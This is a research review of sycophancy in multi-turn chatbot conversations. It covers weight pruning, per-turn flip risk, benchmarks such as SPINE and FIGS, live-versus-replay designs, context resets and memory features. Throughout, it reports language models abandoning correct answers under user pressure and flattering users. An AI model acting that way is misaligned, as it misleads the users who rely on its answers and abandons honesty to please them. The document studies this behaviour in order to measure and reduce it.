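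They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the others to zero, or about one weight in ten million. The table shows how often the models gave in to the user on held-out questions. For the "Random" column, they instead set to zero 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model. For the "Instruction" column, they used a system prompt to instruct the unpruned model to check the user's claims before agreeing.

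| Model and type of pressure | Original | Pruned | Random | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same wording as in selection | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama, objection after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% | 25.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama, objection with an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 89.3% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen, same wording as in selection | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
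| Qwen, objection after the answer | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen, objection with an argument | 72.1% | 45.5% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 66.4% |

Pruning worked in every row, including for kinds of pressure not used to choose the weights. In Llama, the instruction often worked better, but it cut trivia accuracy from 62.4% to 37.2%, while pruning only lowered it to 61.6%. Steering did little, although the researchers applied it only at the last token of the prompt.

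The pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources. When a reliable source endorsed the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before pruning and by 2.86 after. For Qwen, the increases were 24.86 and 18.72. The examples used to choose the weights contained no reliable sources. The pruned models could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not stopped using the context altogether.

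Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were the same as before. Weights selected for plain factual recall overlapped by at most 1%. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the average overlap was 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. Relative to those figures, nearly half of the weights the method could reliably find were also selected with reliable sources.

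These results support part of the representation-driven account, because the weights existed before any conversation and removing them reduced sycophancy both at the first objection and when the user pushed back after an answer. But the results also suggest that much of the component helps the model take in claims from any source, including users' opinions, rather than serving only to please users.

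The case is incomplete. More than half of the selected weights were not shared, and some of these could be specific to deference to users. Pruning also left much of the sycophancy in place, and it had no consistent effect on flattery or on excessive validation in personal advice. The component that makes a model change its answer about the Rhine may therefore have little to do with the replies to students in the MIT study.

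If the updating explanation is right, it could also apply to the loop. When the model concedes that sources differ, that remark becomes another claim in the context, and the model might overestimate its value as evidence at the next turn, even with the same weights. This would fit a mediated account, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it because they stopped after a single objection.

### The missing comparison

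No experiment described so far compares histories from a live argument with histories that match them in every other relevant respect. A pasted transcript has the same effect as the original, so such a comparison can't depend on whether the model really took part. It would test whether the kind of text a loop produces makes the model give way more than similar text produced without one.

In the live condition, a user would argue for a wrong length of the Rhine over five rounds, reacting to each of the model's replies but offering no evidence. The control histories would match the live ones in the number and length of turns and in how often the user states the view. But the researchers would write the user's messages without reference to the model's replies, and the assistant's replies would be neutral. Every history would end with the same objection, word for word.

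The user's views have to match across the live and control conditions at every turn. If the model starts to concede, a live user will probably sound more certain, and a more certain user is a stronger cue. If the live user moves from "I think it's 1,320" to "it's definitely 1,320" at the third turn, the control user should do the same. Otherwise, a higher flip rate in the live condition might be due only to what the user said at the end, which the representation-driven account can easily explain.

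The control also has to match the live condition in the number and order of turns. Chen and colleagues found that all three of their models were more sycophantic when the user's opinion came after the model had answered than when it came with the question. A control that put all the user's statements into one long message would therefore differ from the live condition for reasons unrelated to feedback.

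A third condition, in which the model writes its own replies to the same user messages as in the control, would help locate any effect. If this raised the flip rate to the level of the live condition, the model's own words would be responsible and the user's reactions would add little. In every condition, researchers should count the conversations where the model flipped before the final objection, because leaving them out would remove the cases where a loop had the strongest effect.

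The effect could be small. If a live history raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 22%, about as much as the personal conversations did in the Meta study, researchers would need roughly 6,500 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Using the same questions in each condition would lower that number, but most studies would still need a language model to play the user.

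Some evidence suggests that the choice of simulator isn't critical. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in live simulated conversations, reports similar results with three different simulators, with rates of 38% to 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But with only 100 conversations per pairing, the test could easily have missed a ten-point difference. Simulators may also resemble each other more than they resemble people. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their human experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, the simulated users discussed different topics and their conversations developed differently. Researchers who rely on simulated users for the main comparison should therefore repeat at least part of it with real ones.

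## Testing whether sycophancy grows with the number of turns

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving way at each turn of an argument, no matter what came before. It holds its position through one turn in 90% of conversations, through two in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and through five in 59% (0.9⁵). So it has given way in 41% of conversations by turn 5, and in 93% by turn 25. A graph of that total looks like a model being worn down, even though the chance of giving way is the same 10% at every turn.

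Labelling errors add up in the same way. If the language model used to label the replies mislabels one turn in a hundred as a flip, 22% of conversations will appear to have flipped by turn 25, even if the tested model never flips.

### The per-turn flip risk

A better quantity is the per-turn flip risk, the chance of flipping at a given turn among conversations that have not yet flipped. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, take it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a breakdown. If h(t) is the per-turn flip risk at turn t, the share of conversations still holding after that turn is

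$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) = 1 - \frac{S(t)}{S(t-1)}$$

In the example, h(t) is 0.1 at every turn. When a benchmark gives totals only at turns a and b, the average risk per turn between them is $1 - [S(b)/S(a)]^{1/(b-a)}$.

This measure can mislead too, but only by biasing the trend downward. Suppose half the questions carry a steady 30% risk per turn and the other half a steady 2%. The overall risk is 16% at turn 1, 8% at turn 5, 3% at turn 10 and 2% at turn 25. It falls because the susceptible questions drop out, not because the model becomes more stubborn.

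Real questions can differ in susceptibility by at least this much. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions. After a model had answered, its odds of flipping were about 16 times as high on a question one standard deviation more susceptible than average as on an average question. For a model one standard deviation more susceptible than average, the odds were 5.6 times those of an average model.

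The dropouts can also produce findings that look like psychological effects. Li and colleagues found that conversations lasted longer when the user's messages had changed more in total, and they suggest that models adapt to a shifting discussion. But their confirming analysis uses summaries of each whole conversation, and a conversation that fails at turn 2 has had little time to accumulate change. This probably explains at least part of the apparent protective effect.

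If each conversation's risk stays constant, the overall risk h(t) cannot rise, even when the risk differs between conversations. If h(t) does rise, either the surviving conversations have become riskier or the later messages are stronger than the earlier ones.

### What the long benchmarks show

*SPINE*, by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), has the longest arguments, at up to 25 turns. A second model plays a user who sincerely believes something false, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It reads each of the tested model's replies and writes a one-sentence objection, so the test is a closed loop. The conversation ends early if the tested model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. Vague or conditional concessions don't count.

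Tang and colleagues report totals at every fifth turn, along with the share of questions that each model got wrong at turn 1, before any pressure. These figures are enough to calculate the average per-turn flip risk for each interval, but not the risk at each turn. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 97 of 100 questions correctly at turn 1 and still held to its correct answer on 58 at turn 5. Its average flip risk per turn over the four turns of pressure was $1 - (58/97)^{1/4}$, or 12%.

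| Model | Total by turn 5 | Total by turn 25 | Risk per turn, 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

(The totals include the questions that the models got wrong at turn 1. The risks exclude them.)

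The totals are cumulative, so they rise for every model. In three of the four models, the risk per turn holds steady or falls for most of the conversation. We would expect this if the risk were constant for each question but varied between questions. A loop could also produce this pattern. Even if the risk grows within each conversation, the average risk can stay flat or fall as the more susceptible questions drop out.

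Gemini gave way on 45 of its 94 remaining questions over four turns, then on 42 of the 49 that were left over the next five. Risks that stayed constant across turns can't produce that pattern. But on a separate set of 100 questions built on stereotypes, Gemini's risk of giving way fell from 12% to 5% and then to about 1%. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller rise on the stereotype questions, giving way on none by turn 5 and ten by turn 10.

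Something made those conversations riskier, but it need not have been feedback. The simulated user had to bring a new argument at every turn and could choose among 24 tactics. Emotional appeals preceded a weakening of the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. If the user turned to emotional appeals more often after turn 5, the risk would rise because the messages had become stronger. (The simulated user also chose its tactics in response to the conversation, so these percentages are not clean measures of what each tactic does.)

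Forgetting the correct fact as the text gets longer is a poor general explanation for why the risk of collapse might grow. In *SPINE*, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses for which Tang and colleagues had that reasoning, depending on the model and question set. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes.

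If the self-copying version of the loop-driven account is right, a partial concession, in which a reply drops the correction, should make a later collapse more likely. But Tang and colleagues found that a weakening position did not reliably predict collapse. Of the 26 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 never collapsed, 21 contained a reply where the correction had disappeared, compared with 18 of the 74 in which it collapsed. This shows that Claude often recovered from concessions, but not that they are harmless, because conversations that last all 25 turns have more opportunities for them to occur. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, so its own results call for some extra caution.

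Li and colleagues instead tested nine models with up to eight prewritten objections per question. In a held-out sample of 140 conversations, 88 had failed by the eighth objection, on average at round 5.7. If the risk had been constant, the same number of failures would imply a risk of about 12% per round and an average failure at round 3.9. If the risk also differed between questions, the average would be even earlier, so the risk in this sample must have risen over the rounds. But the objections ranged from mild doubt to strong social pressure, and unless their order varied evenly between conversations, the later ones may have been harder to resist.

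*FIGS* appears to show the steepest growth of all. Eight models each exchanged five messages with a simulated user who adapted to their replies, in 390 scenarios designed to invite sycophancy. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each failure, a judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, compared with 17%, 20%, 26% and 31% from the second through fifth.

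These shares can't be converted into a per-turn flip risk, because the judge quoted the clearest failure in each conversation, not the first. A model that leans towards the user in its second reply and endorses the user's claim outright in its fifth counts as failing in the fifth. About 47% of all the conversations failed, so treating the quoted sentence as the moment of failure would give a risk that climbs from about 3% in the first reply to 22% in the fifth. That calculation probably exaggerates any rise.

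The scenarios also escalate by design. Each has a plan for the user's turns, and the simulated user introduces deadlines, audiences and costs as the conversation goes on. A prompt telling the models to put accuracy first sharply reduced the failures, but the clearest failures were just as concentrated in the late replies. This is some evidence that the timing of the failures reflects the plan and the scoring method more than anything accumulating in the model.

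### One challenge after an answer

Many experiments described as multi-turn contain only one objection. They can compare a claim made in the opening message with the same claim made after the model has answered, but they can't show what happens at the third or tenth turn.

The largest study is the medical one by Ping and colleagues, with 1.2 million trials. In half of them, the user's first message included a false medical claim. In the other half, the model answered the question first and the user then challenged it with the claim. The models agreed with the user in 2.53% of the single-turn trials and 6.99% of the multi-turn ones. Ping and colleagues kept only the multi-turn trials in which the first answer was correct. This should have lowered the multi-turn rate by removing questions that the models couldn't answer, so it doesn't explain the gap.

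The effect of fake evidence was more surprising.

| Support for the false claim | In the opening message | After the model has answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One fabricated source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several fabricated sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Made-up evidence helped the user when it came with the question and hurt when it came as a challenge. The reasoning of two of the models suggests why. When the user cited fake sources, these models spent 24.1% of their sentences assessing the user's claim in the multi-turn trials, against 18.2% in the single-turn ones. With the question already answered, they may have had more room to notice that the source looked wrong. (The pattern was not universal. A single fake source raised the multi-turn rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 7.9% to 12.6%.)

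The same reasoning also may suggest that models copy themselves, or at least respond to their own words. In multi-turn trials where more than 40% of the reasoning was about the model's own earlier answer, the model gave in about 77% of the time, compared with less than 2% where there was little such reasoning. But a model that is about to give in will naturally write about what it got wrong, so this reasoning may be a symptom of giving in rather than a cause.

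Having already answered a question doesn't always make a model more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with questions about images, using only questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's wrong answer 40% of the time when it came with the question and 51% when it came as a challenge after the model had answered. For Grok 4.2, the rate fell from 37% to 11%, and the rates for the other three models rose or fell by less than seven points. When the user claimed authority, Grok's rate fell from 39% to 1%. Having its own correct reasoning in the context seems to have helped Grok resist the wrong answer, but not Claude.

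These experiments measure the flip risk after only one objection. They also show that researchers can't rank messages by how forceful they sound, because adding evidence or authority can lower the risk once the model has committed to an answer.

### Plateaus and attractor states

Claude Sonnet 5's cumulative flip rate in *SPINE* levelled off at 70%, 72% and 74% over the last ten turns. Any cumulative rate flattens once few susceptible questions remain, so this plateau alone doesn't show that a loop had stopped increasing sycophancy. To help decide between the two accounts, a plateau would have to appear in the per-turn flip risk on questions of similar difficulty.

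There is evidence that long conversations stabilize in other respects. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no human in the conversation. When both sides were copies of the same model, their replies moved towards a style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call this an attractor, the mathematical term for a state that a process tends towards from many starting points. When they reran a few models with different random seeds, the debates ended with similar style and content. Giving the models neutral roles instead of opposing sides made little difference to the pattern.

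Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of the conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, which would make this a full feedback loop.

Opinions did not escalate in the same way. Without assigned sides, each model in Ko and Geiping's debates settled at its own level of support for the topics. Grok 4.1 stayed fairly supportive and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly opposed, but neither became steadily more extreme. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself, and models flattered more when paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. These results don't directly measure sycophancy,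 because the topics had no correct answer for a model to abandon. They suggest that interaction can shift a model's replies to some extent, and that its weights strongly influence where they settle.

A loop-driven rise in the risk of sycophancy could therefore stop after a few turns, at a level explained by the model's general tendencies. The mediated account predicts that the strength along the sycophancy direction will stop rising when the risk does. The representation-driven account predicts no rise in risk.

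Researchers could test for an attractor by starting some conversations with a concession from the model and others with a firm refusal, then sending the same objections in both. If the flip risks converge after several turns, the opening has only a temporary effect. If the risk remains higher in the conversations that began with a concession, the effect is lasting.

### Equal pressure and neutral turns

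If the objections get stronger as the conversation goes on, even a component with a fixed response will produce a rising risk of sycophancy. The simplest remedy is to send the same objection every time, although real users rarely do this. A more natural option is to shuffle a set of objections for each conversation, so that each one appears equally often at every turn. This keeps the average pressure constant across turns, even if nobody knows how strong each objection is.

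Researchers also need neutral turns, because models change their answers even without pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict for the assistant, then had the user either object or say something like "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". A version of OLMo-3 7B from partway through its training abandoned the verdict with a probability of 0.46 after the neutral line. Counting all of these changes as sycophancy would greatly overstate it, so Huang and Cai count only the extra changes that an objection causes. By the end of the model's pretraining, the probability of abandoning the verdict was 0.54 higher after an opposing opinion than after the neutral line.

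A longer experiment can replace the earlier objections with neutral turns of the same length. If the flip risk at turn 6 is the same in both versions and higher than at turn 1, the length of the conversation is responsible. If the risk is higher only after the objections, the objections themselves have had an effect.

Even this would not show feedback, because the objections could simply add up, as in the pressure version of the loop-driven account.

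### Live conversation and replay

Researchers can test whether the back-and-forth matters by comparing live conversations with fixed replays. They save the simulated user's messages from a live conversation, then send them in the same order to a fresh copy of the same model, with the same question.

With the right precautions, the user's messages are the same in both conditions, including any growth in their length, anger or certainty. The conditions differ in whether each message responds to what the copy of the model being tested has just written. A higher flip risk in the live condition would point to feedback through the user. A rise in flip risk over turns within the replay condition would not, since it could come from accumulated pressure, longer text or the model's own replies. If the two conditions give the same result, the user's reactions add little, but the model could still be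 copying its own earlier replies.

The replayed messages have to come from live conversations, because scripts written in advance differ from an adaptive user in more than feedback. *SPINE* compares its adaptive user with scripts that other researchers wrote. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and in 20% with the scripts. When the adaptive user was limited to the four strategies in the scripts, the rate was 33%, so more than half of the gap came from the wider choice of tactics. The other 13 points could reflect the user's reactions or just better-written objections.

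A replay can also go wrong because some of the messages won't fit the new conversation, and the mismatch might change the answer. Conversations can diverge quickly. When *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) replayed 1,033 messages from trainee therapists to the simulated patient that had originally received them, the new replies matched the originals in how much the patient disclosed only 54% of the time. The study therefore compared the replays with each other instead of with the live results.

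Replayed messages that no longer fit the conversation may matter less when the recording comes from the same model, since *TurnFlow* (Chen et al.) found that such replays rarely changed the verdict. Researchers should still have someone who doesn't know the results mark the messages that don't fit.

Dropouts can also bias the comparison in a less obvious way. If live conversations stop when the model flips, a recording contains a fifth message only if the original model held out for four turns. A replay that reaches turn 5 therefore involves a question on which two copies of the model have each held out for four turns. In the earlier example, with half the questions at 30% and half at 2%, the flip risk at turn 5 would be 7.8% in the live condition and 3.8% in the replay. The live risk would be about twice as high even with no feedback. Running each question many times in both conditions and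 comparing the risks question by question largely avoids this bias.

Even if the live risk is still higher after all these precautions, the model itself may not have become more willing to give way. A live user can press hardest when the model wavers, and an unchanging component would respond to that well-timed cue. The Bayesian simulation of an unchanging chatbot described earlier supports a similar point about the user's beliefs.

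*BayesBench* (2026) offers a way to measure the model's own tendency. It tracks a model's moral judgments as the model learns the facts of a dispute, either through a live simulated conversation or from a list to which the assistant replies only "Noted." At each step, the researchers add a multiple-choice question to the conversation, record the answer and remove both before continuing. Researchers studying sycophancy could do the same with a standard objection at every turn. The objection would then have the same wording in the live, replayed and neutral conditions, and raising it would not affect the rest of the conversation.

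This test would need more conversations than the existing benchmarks have. Suppose the risk of flipping at turn 10 is 15% in the live condition and 10% in the replay condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 680 conversations per condition in which the model had not flipped before turn 10. At a steady risk of 10% per turn, only 39% of conversations would reach turn 10 without a flip, so researchers would have to start with nearly 1,800 per condition. *SPINE* has 100 conversations per model and question set, and by turn 10 Gemini had not flipped in seven of those on false presuppositions.

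## Resetting the context partway through a conversation

People use the word "reset" for three things. After five rounds of argument about whether the Rhine is 1,320 kilometres long, the user can write, "Forget what I said and answer again." The software can delete some of the earlier messages or replace them with a summary. Or the user can open a new chat, which removes the whole conversation. The request to forget makes the context longer and deletes nothing, so every claim that the river is 1,320 kilometres long is still there when the model writes its next reply.

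In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman compared all three in seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. For each question, Shnaidman chose a wrong option at random in advance. The user then pushed that option in three messages without giving a reason, saying first that it might be right, then that the user was pretty sure of it, and finally that it was definitely right. The model answered after every message, and its answers stayed in the history.

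Instead of sampling replies, Shnaidman read off the probability that the model gave to each option. The main measure is the hysteresis gap,

$$\Delta^{\rho} = p^{\rho}(w) - p^{\text{clean}}(w)$$

Here w is the wrong answer that the user pushed, ρ is the type of reset, and "clean" means that the model received the question with no earlier conversation. (Hysteresis is a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause, like the magnetism that stays in a piece of iron after the magnet has gone.)

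On MMLU-Pro questions, Mistral-7B gave the answer the user was pushing for a probability of 9% before any pressure and 92% after the third message. When the user then asked it to ignore the earlier messages and answer from factual knowledge, the probability fell only to 75%, which was still 66 percentage points above the starting level. Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA recovered almost fully, going from 10% to 93% and back to 11%. Across the 14 pairings of a model with a question set, the probability after this request was on average 30 percentage points above the starting level.

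The gaps were mostly larger on MMLU-Pro, where the models got less than half of the clean questions right and so had fewer correct answers to return to. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the gaps, because after the pressure and the reset, Mistral got 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions that it answered correctly with no history wrong.

### Instructions and deletions

Shnaidman counted a pairing as recovered if the gap, the accuracy and three other measures all came close to their clean values.

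| Type of reset | What remains of the argument | Pairings recovered |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore it | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| System prompt says to ignore unsupported claims | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| User asks the model to verify its answer | Everything | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A note that the user discussed some options | 11 of 14 |
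| Factual reconstruction | A note that prior claims don't count | 12 of 14 |
| Full deletion, with or without a reset instruction | Nothing | 14 of 14 |

The standard is strict, and it makes the verbal resets look a little worse than they were. Qwen2.5-7B's return to 11% on TruthfulQA didn't count as a recovery, because its accuracy was still about three percentage points below the clean level. (The published gaps also fit the count of two for a simple request only if Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA counts as recovered. It overshot, ending 0.058 *below* its clean level, and the stated rule allows 0.025 in either direction.)

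The results for the summary and the reconstruction are less impressive than they look, because neither text named the answer that the user had pushed, so the model could not favour it. In the few pairings that failed, the new wording itself must have changed the answers. Both operations were in effect deletions with a new preamble. A summary of a real argument would probably mention what the user believed, so it might work much less well.

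A retraction seems to act on a model as another piece of text with its own effects. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. If candidate B has both priority and the highest score, and the user then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice. Every model had chosen correctly before the withdrawal, but afterwards they stayed with B only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal did call for a different candidate, they switched correctly 93.1% of the time. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on cases like B's by an average of only 3.2 points across four tasks.

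That is the opposite of the error in Shnaidman's experiment, where models kept the answer that the user had withdrawn. In neither case did the retraction simply cancel the effect of the user's claim. Successful verbal resets are also harder to interpret as a result, because a model might return to the right answer just by moving away from whatever the user had said. Llama's overshoot could be an example of this. Researchers could check for it by including questions where the user's claim was correct and the model would have agreed with it anyway.

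### What else could leave a gap

A long history might change the answers regardless of its content, or the model might favour any answer mentioned in the context. Shnaidman tested both possibilities by replacing the pressure with other text while keeping the final request to answer from factual knowledge.

| Before the final request | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| Neutral turns, as many as in the pressure history | −0.007 |
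| A quoted claim, with a warning that it isn't evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the answer | 0.165 |
| Three messages of pressure | 0.303 |

Length clearly isn't responsible for the effect. Shnaidman also concludes that merely mentioning the answer doesn't explain it. That is true of the full 0.303, but one bland remark about what "some people" say produced more than half of it. The comparison is also uneven, because the pressure history named the answer at least three times and included the model's replies. Three bland remarks might have produced more of the effect.

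In another control, the user pushed the correct answer with the same confidence. After being asked to ignore this, the models still gave the correct answer an average probability of 75.5%, though they got only about half of the questions right without any conversation history. Shnaidman uses this to show that confident repetition alone doesn't push models into error. The result also suggests that a correct claim still influences models after a reset, much as a wrong one does. This fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives too much weight to the user.

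In another test, Shnaidman kept the whole history and added a note labelled as trusted evidence, built from the benchmark's own reference answers. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The note nearly gave the answer away, but the result shows that a credible source can outweigh the earlier pressure even when the history remains.

### What deletion can and cannot test

All three accounts predict the 14 out of 14 result for full deletion, so it is almost no help in identifying the cause of sycophancy. In one of the two versions, the prompt after deletion matched the clean prompt word for word.

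Deleting only some of the messages is more informative. In five pairings with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure messages one at a time, starting with the most forceful.

| Pressure messages left | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.462 |
| Mild and medium | 0.408 |
| Mild only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

The gap was larger with more of the argument, as the loop-driven account predicts. But the mildest message alone produced 60% of the gap, and each more forceful message added less than the one before, so the effect doesn't seem to accelerate. Some flattening is inevitable, though, because a question on which the model has already given in can't add much more to the average.

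The series also lacks the most helpful condition, which would delete the two earlier messages and keep only "definitely". If that message alone left a gap of about 0.46, the number of rounds would hardly matter. If it left a gap of 0.28, as the mild message did, the number of rounds would explain most of the difference.

Even a perfect series of this kind would show persistence, not feedback. Shnaidman wrote the user's messages in advance, so they didn't depend on the model's replies. If an internal component responded to every statement of the user's view in the context, removing those statements would produce the same decline. The history also contained the model's own wrong answers, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the user's messages.

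Earlier turns may have less influence once the conversation moves to a new question. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked models a series of different questions on similar topics, with the user suggesting an answer to each. When the suggestions were wrong, three open models were sycophantic 25% of the time after a sycophantic reply and 11% of the time after one that wasn't. The latest reply had the most influence, and replies two or three turns back had a little. In GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, sycophancy hardly depended on earlier replies when the suggestions were wrong.

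When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the dependence went away. Changing the subject may therefore partly reset the context without deleting anything. Alternatively, neighbouring questions on one topic may be similarly hard, so the sycophantic replies cluster, and shuffling breaks up the clusters. Simhi and colleagues partly addressed this by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different text before it. The dependence was about as strong as before, though they could use only questions that the model had answered both ways.

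### Resuming the pressure after a reset

Shnaidman's protocol ends with the reset. A more telling experiment would start the argument again afterwards and track how quickly the model gives way.

After the reset, the pressure has to resume at the strength it had reached. If researchers instead delete everything and replay the conversation from its first message, the second run will match the first on average whatever the mechanism, because the model receives the same contexts again.

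Suppose the user's objections about the Rhine get firmer over five turns, from "I think it's 1,320" to "It's definitely 1,320", and the model's chance of giving the wrong length rises from 12% to 50%. Either the firmer wording or the accumulated argument could have caused the rise. After turn 5, the researchers delete everything except the question and the model's first, correct answer. The user then sends the firmest objection at turn 6 and at every later turn. The invented figures below show the results if only the wording matters (top row) and if only the accumulated argument does (bottom row).

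| Chance of a wrong answer | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6, after the reset | Turn 8 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued component | 12% | 27% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accumulation | 12% | 27% | 50% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The curves are identical until the reset. An immediate return to 50% would favour a component that responds to the current cue, and slow regrowth along the original curve would favour accumulation. A real model would probably fall between the two. If it restarted at 27%, which is halfway between 12% and 50% in log-odds, the wording and the accumulated argument would each account for half of the rise.

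Differences this large would take few conversations to detect. About 25 with the reset and 25 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 12% at turn 6. Most of the experiments discussed so far would need hundreds or thousands of conversations.

The objection after the reset has to make sense on its own, since "As I keep telling you" would refer to deleted messages. Researchers should also reset every conversation, including those where the model had already given in. Leaving those out could lower the rate of giving in after the reset, which would look like evidence for accumulation. A third group of conversations should have neutral messages in place of the deleted ones, in case a shorter context is enough to change the answers.

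As in the turn-counting experiments, slow regrowth wouldn't prove that the user's reactions matter. To test the mediated account, researchers would also need to measure whether activation along a sycophancy direction dropped at the reset and then grew back.

Part of this design has a precedent in a different field. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked chatbots the same questions from a simulated psychotherapy, either in one continuous conversation or in a new conversation each time. The researchers counted the recurring themes in each answer, fitted a slope to the counts over each session, and compared the two conditions. They also divided the average count with resets by the average with the full history. A similar ratio for flips would be near 1 if only the current message mattered, and much lower if the model needed the earlier argument.

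### Memory that survives a new chat

Opening a new chat may not remove all information from earlier conversations. Many assistants now have a memory feature that stores notes from past conversations and adds some or all of them to the context of later ones. A sentence such as "User believes the Rhine is 1,320 kilometres long" can be in the prompt before the user types anything.

*Recalling Too Well* measures the effect of such notes. The researchers had one language model play a user with a misconception and another play an assistant who politely corrected it, for up to four messages each. They then asked the model under test a related multiple-choice question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the answer that the misconception implied, among questions it had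 answered correctly without context.

| Given along with the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral dilemmas, Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens but had about seven times the effect of the full conversation, probably because Mem0 recorded the user's view and dropped the assistant's correction. In one case, a parent argued that changing a baby's diaper could wait if the baby wasn't upset, and the assistant explained why it shouldn't, but the note kept only the parent's opinion.

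Other results support this explanation. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had endorsed the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). When the researchers made Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well, the rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. Averaged over the systems, the notes also produced less sycophancy when formatted as chat history than when labelled as memories.

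The moral results may overstate the problem somewhat. If the only context a model has is that a parent is relaxed about diapers, it might answer as if the question were what suits that parent. The increases were only a few points on science and medicine, where that reading makes less sense.

A user's change of mind did carry over. When the user eventually accepted the correction and restated the right view, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas was 6.9%. In Shnaidman's experiment, the user admitted the error but never gave the right answer, and clean behaviour returned in only two pairings. A retraction may work much better when it puts a competing claim into the context.

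Extracted notes don't always produce more sycophancy than the full transcript. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested factual questions after long dialogues in which the user had mentioned a misleading belief or preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's view 18.7% of the time without the dialogue, 32.7% with the full dialogue, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven memory systems. Presumably these dialogues contained less disagreement, so there was no correction for the notes to omit.

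Instructions were about as unreliable here as in the reset experiment. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised average performance by 5.2 points with the full dialogue but slightly lowered it with three memory systems. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as the question reinforcing the influence of memory, but the question also makes models without memory abandon correct answers, so memory isn't needed to explain the drop.

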